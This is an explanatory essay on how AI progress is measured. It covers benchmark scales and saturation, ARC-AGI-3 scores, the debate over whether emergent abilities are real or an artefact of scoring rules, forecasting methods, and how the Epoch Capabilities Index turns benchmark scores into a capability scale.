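# Measuring progress in AI when new abilities appear suddenly

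## Background: scores, scales and three kinds of sudden gain

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing the scores. As with school exam marks, a higher score shows which model did better, but a point does not represent the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Scores are therefore adequate for picking the best model, but not for judging whether the past six months brought an unusual advance. One model may gain a few points and become able to do work that no earlier model could do, while another gains thirty points and people find little new to do with it.

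### Models, training and loss

Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, say this text usually includes all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites.

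Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, and lower is better. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, the error on that token is −ln p, and the loss is the mean of these errors over a long text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability is always one half, the loss is about 0.69. Some developers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (4 and 2 in these two cases). According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

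In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code, a list of known answers, or a judge. Developers used this stage to produce reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. On some tests, pretraining barely raises scores, but later training raises them a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) notes that models with pretraining alone still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's coloured-grid puzzles from 2019. But o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had reached 53.0% on those puzzles by May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

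### Floors and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. For several years the most widely quoted benchmark for language models was MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues built from 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing earns 25%.

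The team tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, on MMLU. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. The three smaller versions all scored close to chance, and the largest of them beat the smallest by only a tenth of a percentage point despite having nearly five times as many parameters. The extra parameters still improved the models in ways that MMLU did not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that on older, easier tests of common sense and language understanding, the small versions started well above chance and improved more steadily with size.

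*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how MMLU scores levelled off near the maximum. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that chance could account for the differences, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. Because GPT-4 left room for only about seven more points, the flat scores after it are not evidence that models had stopped improving.

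Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, rose from the bottom of the scale to the top much faster. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The score depends on both finishing levels and using few actions. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the model finishes it in a, the model earns (h/a)², up to a cap. It earns nothing for a level it does not finish.

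When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 0.25%. The foundation's April paper puts Opus ahead, at 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. When scores are this close to zero, even the models' order is unreliable. The foundation had the same problem with its previous benchmark, and advised against reading anything into scores under 5%.

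By November, eight months after the benchmark seemed hopeless, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal gives the highest score with the standard harness as 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The benchmark can no longer measure progress with the adapted harness, because a model has already reached the maximum score.

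### What kind of scale a score is

Measurement theory classifies scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. An interval scale also has a unit of constant size. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so its values can also be compared as multiples. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the second temperature is about 3.5% higher.

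Exam marks belong to two of these classes at once. As a count of correct answers, a mark is on a ratio scale, and 60 is twice 30. But almost everyone uses the mark to judge how much mathematics the candidate knows, and for that purpose it supports little more than a ranking. Ratios between marks then depend on where zero is set. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4% is almost double GPT-3's 43.9%. If zero is moved to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the scale is stretched so that a perfect paper is still 100%, the same results become 25% for GPT-3 and 82% for GPT-4, which is more than three times as much.

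Intervals break down for a different reason. Whoever writes the test decides how many questions to put at each level of difficulty. Suppose problems come in ten equally spaced levels of difficulty, and a model of ability 4 solves every problem up to level 4 and none above it. Four models come out half a year apart, with abilities 4, 5, 6 and 7. Three people each write a benchmark of 100 problems. The first puts ten problems at every level. The second happens to put 55 at level 6 and five at each of the others. The third writes mostly easy problems, with 20 at each of levels 1 to 4, ten at level 5, five at level 6, two at level 7 and one at each of levels 8 to 10.

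| Model | True ability | Even benchmark | Benchmark crowded at level 6 | Mostly easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 5 | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Third | 6 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Fourth | 7 | 70% | 85% | 97% |

In this example, true ability rises by the same amount from each model to the next. Scores on the even benchmark rise in a straight line. On the crowded benchmark, they jump sharply at the third model and then barely change. On the easy benchmark, progress appears to stall. All three benchmarks rank the four models in the same order. Real benchmark writers do not know the models' true abilities, so they cannot tell which of these kinds of benchmark they have made.

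Saying that progress leapt therefore needs more than an ordering of scores, which is enough to say that one model is better than another. The claim that one model is better stays true under any rescaling that preserves the order. The claim that the latest step was a leap means that the gap between the third model and the second is larger than the gap between the second and the first, and the claim that progress has slowed means the opposite. In general, such comparisons between gaps stay true only if the rescaling changes just the unit and the zero, replacing each score x by px + q with p positive. A scale that is fixed up to such changes is called an interval scale. Order alone does settle one special case. If scores rose throughout, the advance from 2020 to 2024 was larger than the advance from 2020 to 2023, because it contains it. But order alone can't settle whether this year's advance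 was larger than last year's, because the two periods are adjacent and neither contains the other.

The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 makes the scale even less linear by squaring efficiency relative to a human baseline. A model that finishes every level with five times as many actions as the baseline scores (1/5)², or 4%. If it halves its actions, it scores 16%, and if it halves them again, it scores 64%. The two savings are proportionally equal, but the first adds 12 points and the second adds 48, so a chart of the scores would show progress speeding up. Both gains are real differences in what the benchmark measures, which is squared efficiency in unfamiliar games, but people who cite the chart usually want a conclusion about AI.

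Combining many benchmarks might cancel out their distortions. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. But if test writers all design their tests around the models available at the time, the distortions may run in the same direction instead of cancelling.

### Three things people call sudden

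One kind of gain that people call sudden is a steep rise in score as models grow larger, such as GPT-3's rise from 26.0% to 43.9% on MMLU. This rise is measured against the number of parameters rather than time, since OpenAI's programming interface offered all four sizes of GPT-3 side by side. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with no gradual rise in score between them. They dispute whether the abruptness comes from the model or from the scoring rule. The MMLU results suggest that the model size needed to score above chance doesn't depend only on the questions. UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained further on other question-answering data, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as the largest GPT-3. Even its 60-million-parameter version scored about 29%.

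Another kind of sudden gain is a steep rise in scores from one release to the next, plotted by date. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The same article puts Anthropic's own Fable-class models at around 20%, which would make the rise much smaller. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. A chart of these scores does not isolate the cause of a rise, because a company may change the model's size, the training data, the reinforcement learning and the features around the model between releases, and the chart shows only their combined effect.

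The third event is that a model does a new kind of task at a useful level. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier tests contained a planted route for the attacker, but this one did not, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. We don't need an interval scale to see that the newer models can reliably do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not. The size of the change is harder to judge, because pass-or-fail counts also have a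 floor and don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close many times or never.

These events can occur separately. GPT-3's score on MMLU rose steeply with model size, but the largest version still got more than half the questions wrong and mastered no professional subject. It scored 69% in its best subject, US foreign policy, and 26% in college chemistry, about what random guessing would get.

Claude Opus 5 is a more contested case because people disagree about what its leap on ARC-AGI-3 consisted of. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, and had some evidence for this. The model solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, and wrote out the rules of some games as algebra. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved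 far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and tied statistically with two other models. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although the results cannot establish what data Anthropic used. If that explanation is right, most of the leap was greater skill at one family of puzzles, and a smaller part was the general ability to cope with unfamiliar rules that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure.

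### Abilities of models and uses for people

A model has a qualitatively new ability when it can do, at a useful level, a kind of task that earlier models could not. A newly enabled function is something people can use a model for but could not use earlier models for. The ability is a property of the model, while the function also depends on the product around the model and on the user.

A model can gain an ability without its users being able to use it. The AI Security Institute tested versions of OpenAI's models without the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have, so the results on Zero Energy don't automatically apply to what a paying customer gets. Users can also miss out on an ability because they lack skill or because the model misreads what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves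 extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he found was negative, though people who knew how to frame a request could still get a great deal out of the model.

A function can also appear without any change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under a set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings from its API, one that retained the reasoning between steps and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Either the first test missed an ability the model already had, or the ability belongs to the model and the settings together.

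François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, counts general settings that are open to every customer towards the model's score. He excludes software that someone built to beat the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. The foundation's own trials show why. On one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University, so much of the ability came from the people who wrote the harness. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

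The line shifts over time, however. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as external software wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the technique internally and sold it as part of a model, o1. A function that skilled users could get out of the older system then counted as an ability of the new one.

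## Whether sudden abilities come from the model or from the scoring rule

The steep rise in GPT-3's MMLU score between 13 and 175 billion parameters is one of the results behind the dispute over emergence. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares such results with the loss, which falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training text and compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training). On a chart with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, so a developer can forecast a model's loss before training it.

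Scores on particular tasks improve less regularly as models grow. GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models stayed under 30% on MMLU with fewer than 6 billion parameters and reached 60% with 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific ability to forecasting the weather, which is harder for a given day than for a season. Researchers average the loss over text that contains very little addition, so a model can quickly get better at addition while the average hardly moves. The comparison doesn't explain why the jump happens, which the team said was unclear.

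Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed many cases of emergent abilities and gave the term its standard definition, an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near chance until models reach a critical scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3, for example, could add four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters. Some techniques followed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only at around 100 billion parameters.

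Scores that stay flat as models grow don't show that a still larger model will fail. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general type, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

The size at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where GPT-3 failed with 175 billion, possibly because Google trained PaLM on better data. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests.

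Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their work, that steady improvement on long answers can look like a sudden jump if the scoring rule gives credit only for a perfect answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. They considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

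### The mirage argument

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed the objection as a simple mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting a token right, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly. Now suppose a task takes L tokens, or more generally L steps, and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the chance of earning the point is p^L. If the score is instead the number of wrong steps, it is L(1 − p) on average.

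| Chance of getting each step right | All 10 steps right | Wrong steps out of 10 | All 50 steps right | Wrong steps out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

If the three rows are three successive models, the first two appear unable to do the 50-step task and the third usually succeeds, even though the second makes only half as many wrong steps as the first. A small test can exaggerate this contrast. The first model's true score on the long task is about 0.5%, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero about 60% of the time. An evaluator would then conclude that the model could not do the task.

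The formula fits GPT-3's three-digit addition scores fairly well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting one digit right is the cube root of the score. That gives less than 0.22 for the models under 6 billion parameters, 0.43 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. The last rise is still the largest, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in size, while the rise before it covers roughly a doubling. The sudden bend mostly disappears when we plot the chance per digit against the logarithm of size.

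Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability appeared abruptly when answers were four or five digits long. They then re-marked the same answers by counting how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct each one, and the improvement became smooth. Finally, they returned to all-or-nothing marking but added many more questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

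"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results to analyse the other models with claimed emergent abilities, which weren't available to query. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on one of Wei's hand-compiled lists appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model's most probable option is the right one. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, because if most tasks use them, most of the sudden jumps will appear under them even if the rules don't cause the jumps.

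The team also searched the results automatically, using a measure that divides the total rise in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four sizes rise by 85 points in total with a median step of 10, which gives 8.5. An even rise over the same range gives 3. By this measure, at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence.

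Their test on LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public, is more direct. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image networks. The networks were improving smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the team counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off.

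An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. The paper concludes more narrowly that some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

### When only a perfect answer will do

For many tasks, a partly correct answer is useless. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a proof with 49 sound steps and one false one doesn't prove the theorem. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, respond to the mirage argument by saying that what people care about in practice may itself be discontinuous. In the table above, a model that improves from 0.95 to 0.99 per step goes from completing about 8% of 50-step jobs to about 61%. For someone who needs the whole job done, that is a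 large change, even though the model improved gradually.

This reply doesn't refute the mirage argument's explanation of where the jump comes from. The argument is weaker in assuming that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. On long tasks the assumption can be badly wrong, because a model that checks its own work can repair mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, then learns to notice and fix four out of five of its errors. Its effective success rate per step becomes 99%, and its score on the 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%, although it makes as many initial mistakes as before. The scoring rule magnifies the rise, but the model has also learned something new, and the final score doesn't separate the two effects.

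### Thresholds in the loss

The formula p^L can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter and L is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to scoring that gives a model no credit until it assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. If so, the jumps should disappear when evaluators measure the probabilities directly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities still appear suddenly under a continuous scoring rule. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start.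 On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, in English and in Chinese. On MMLU and C-Eval, the flat stretch remained when the team used a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, so the improvement during the flat stretch may not support Schaeffer and colleagues. A model that picks one of four options at random, giving it a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. If it only becomes less confident and gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75. Du and colleagues point out that the models didn't get below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

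They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition works best within one family of models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. A loss of 2.2 on one company's data is not comparable with 2.2 on another's. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that loss corresponds to ability even across different architectures and ways of dividing text, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Reinforcement learning also complicates the definition, because it can greatly raise a score after pretraining has ended and its loss is fixed, as it did on ARC-AGI-1.

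Schaeffer and colleagues had split emergence into two claims, that the change is sharp and that it is unpredictable. Du's curves support the second claim much better than the first. Scores climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping, but someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve would have had no reason to expect the climb.

### Forecasting an ability from below the threshold

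Snell and colleagues tried to predict the point at which scores start to rise. They found flat stretches on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used continuous scores. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. They describe the score as B + A × max(E − loss, 0), so it stays at a floor of B until the loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as the loss falls further. They aim to estimate E while every available model still scores B.

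Fine-tuned models rise above the floor score earlier, at a higher loss, and fine-tuning on more examples makes this happen earlier still. The team fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and measured how E moved. They then extrapolated the trend down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate E for models without fine-tuning. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they predicted when models with 7 and 13 billion would rise above the floor on four tests. Every estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss.

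The method can forecast only a short way ahead. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model used for the forecast on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two tests. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's prediction of a score at a thousand times the compute, for an ability that smaller models had already begun to show. They also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test the estimate.

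It is unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or brings out one that the small model already had. If the ability was already there, then some abilities that researchers call absent from small models are present but hard to elicit.

### Luck in training

Most charts of score against size use one model per size. But training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that many apparent breakthroughs come from this randomness.

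Suppose a model either learns a skill and scores 90%, or doesn't and scores zero. Over five increasing model sizes, the chance of learning it rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many training runs rises steadily, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But a developer who trains one model at each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and report that the skill emerges at the third size. With other random seeds, it could have appeared at the second or the fourth.

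Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small networks that learned addition. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40-digit numbers, and repeated the training with 200 seeds at each size. The scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. They did find an abrupt threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared, but most networks needed to be larger than that to succeed.

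They also tested language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, making 80 versions of each by randomising the final layers and training again. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the versions with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other scored 25% or more. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. The smaller versions still split into two groups when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, which counts against the idea that continuous scores always make breakthroughs disappear. But the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, which is much less to learn than the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

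*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces similar jumps to events inside the model. It follows ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. At least in these small models, then, some jumps are real changes in the model. Repeating the experiment with dozens of frontier models would be far too expensive, so how much luck matters at that scale remains unknown.

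### The record of prediction

If the choice of score explained every jump, a better score should make performance on every task predictable. Attempts so far have had mixed results. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified one difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where the result also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40, but the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The model now gets the question wrong, although it gives the right answer a higher probability than before. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

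Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A few months later, however, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported that accuracy on several popular benchmarks could be predicted from the training budget. Differences in experimental conditions may explain much of the disagreement. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law in controlled experiments, but that predictions of task scores are generally much noisier than predictions of loss.

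*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast other networks' scores instead of assuming a simple law. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But part of its input is the accuracy a model has already reached, so a low average error doesn't mean it could predict an ability while scores are still at chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from the recent literature that better scoring rules reduce irregularity without eliminating it. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

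### Emergence without a jump

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that both sides misuse the word "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole can replace a detailed description of the parts and still predict what happens. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses pressure and mass to predict how water flows without following each molecule. This definition doesn't require a sudden change, and a sudden change isn't enough to meet it, since a computer program may fail until its last line is in place and then work perfectly.

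On this view, evidence of emergence has to come from inside the model. One candidate is a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which is far more compact than a list of moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this case unproven, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and because the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

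Their definition suits questions about how a model works, but it would leave much of the original problem without a name. Someone preparing for a dangerous ability needs to know when it will arrive, regardless of whether it comes from a compact internal theory or a huge collection of tricks. For that purpose, the definition of Wei and colleagues remains more useful, as long as people don't take it as a claim about what happens inside the model.

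### What each side has established about measurement

Schaeffer and colleagues have established that a sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score is not enough to show a sudden jump in the model's ability. An evaluator who wants to claim one should also mark the same answers with partial credit, and use enough questions to distinguish a score of 0.5% from zero. Schaeffer's critics have established that partial credit doesn't always reveal steady progress. On some tasks, models score at chance even on continuous measures, and in those cases a flat line is poor evidence that the ability is far off. Zhao's results also show that evaluators can't reliably locate a threshold with only one model of each size.

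GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the simulated network Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra always did. Recording how far each attempt got would help explain the difference. If GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed most of the stages and failed at a different one each time, a modest gain in reliability per stage could account for most of the change. If it always stopped at the same stage, GPT-6.2 Astra had probably learned to do something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

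## One number for general capability: benchmark indexes and training loss

Stage-by-stage records can show what changed between two models on one test, but each benchmark saturates too soon to measure AI progress over several years. To measure that, researchers can combine many benchmarks into one index or track pretraining loss instead. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how far companies could rely on loss when deciding whether to slow down.

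### How the index turns scores into capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's Elo rating, which predicts the chance of beating a given opponent, and D to the rating of a chess puzzle.

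We can invert the curve to calculate capability from a score. If s is the score, then α(C − D) = ln(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 88% gives odds of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and a logarithm of about 2. A score of 27% gives odds of about 0.37 and a logarithm of about −1. On a benchmark with α = 1, models with these two scores are about three units of capability apart, whatever the benchmark's difficulty. If α were 2, they would be only about 1.5 units apart, because a smaller improvement in capability produces the same rise in score on a steeper benchmark.

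### Joining old models to new ones

Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and both values are still unknown for a newer benchmark, B.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 27% | not tested |
| Second | 73% | 12% |
| Third | 88% | 27% |
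| Newest | not tested | 73% |

Results on benchmark A place the first three models at capabilities of −1, 1 and 2. On B, the log-odds of the second and third models are −2 and −1. One unit of capability raised the log-odds by one, so B also has a discrimination of 1, and its difficulty must be 3. The newest model is one unit above B's difficulty, at 4, which is five units ahead of the oldest model.

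The answer depends heavily on the models in the middle. If the second model had scored 5% on B instead of 12%, a difference of seven questions on a 100-question test, its log-odds would have been about −3. B's discrimination would then be 2 and its difficulty 2.5, and the newest model would be at 3 instead of 4, which reduces the measured progress by a fifth.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the numbers together, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after leaving out any model with results on three or fewer. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Changing the minimum number of benchmarks per model made little difference to the results, but doing so can't make up for the missing comparisons between the oldest and newest tests.

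The index also uses one average score per benchmark, because results for individual questions often weren't available. This makes it sensitive to how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, its questions get about twice the weight, although no model has answered any new questions.

### What a unit means

The formula doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change C − D, and doubling them all while halving every α doesn't change α(C − D). Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Each additional unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by e, about 2.7. It multiplies them by 7.4 on a benchmark with a discrimination of 2,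 and by 1.6 on one with a discrimination of 0.5.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing other differences in score with the gap between these two familiar models. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between them. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people's impressions of models are vague and also depend on speed and price, which the index leaves out.

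The published ECI uses a different zero and unit from the paper's scale, so o3 scores 147 on it and 2.51 in the paper. Because the zero is arbitrary on both scales, GPT-5's score of 2.65 in the paper doesn't mean it is 66% more capable than GPT-4, which scores 1.60.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic uses the same statistical method but combines internal and external benchmarks. The internal benchmarks let Anthropic measure abilities that public ones cover badly, but they also make the index harder for outsiders to check. The difference between an AECI score and an ECI score is meaningless.

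### The assumed curve sets the size of the gaps

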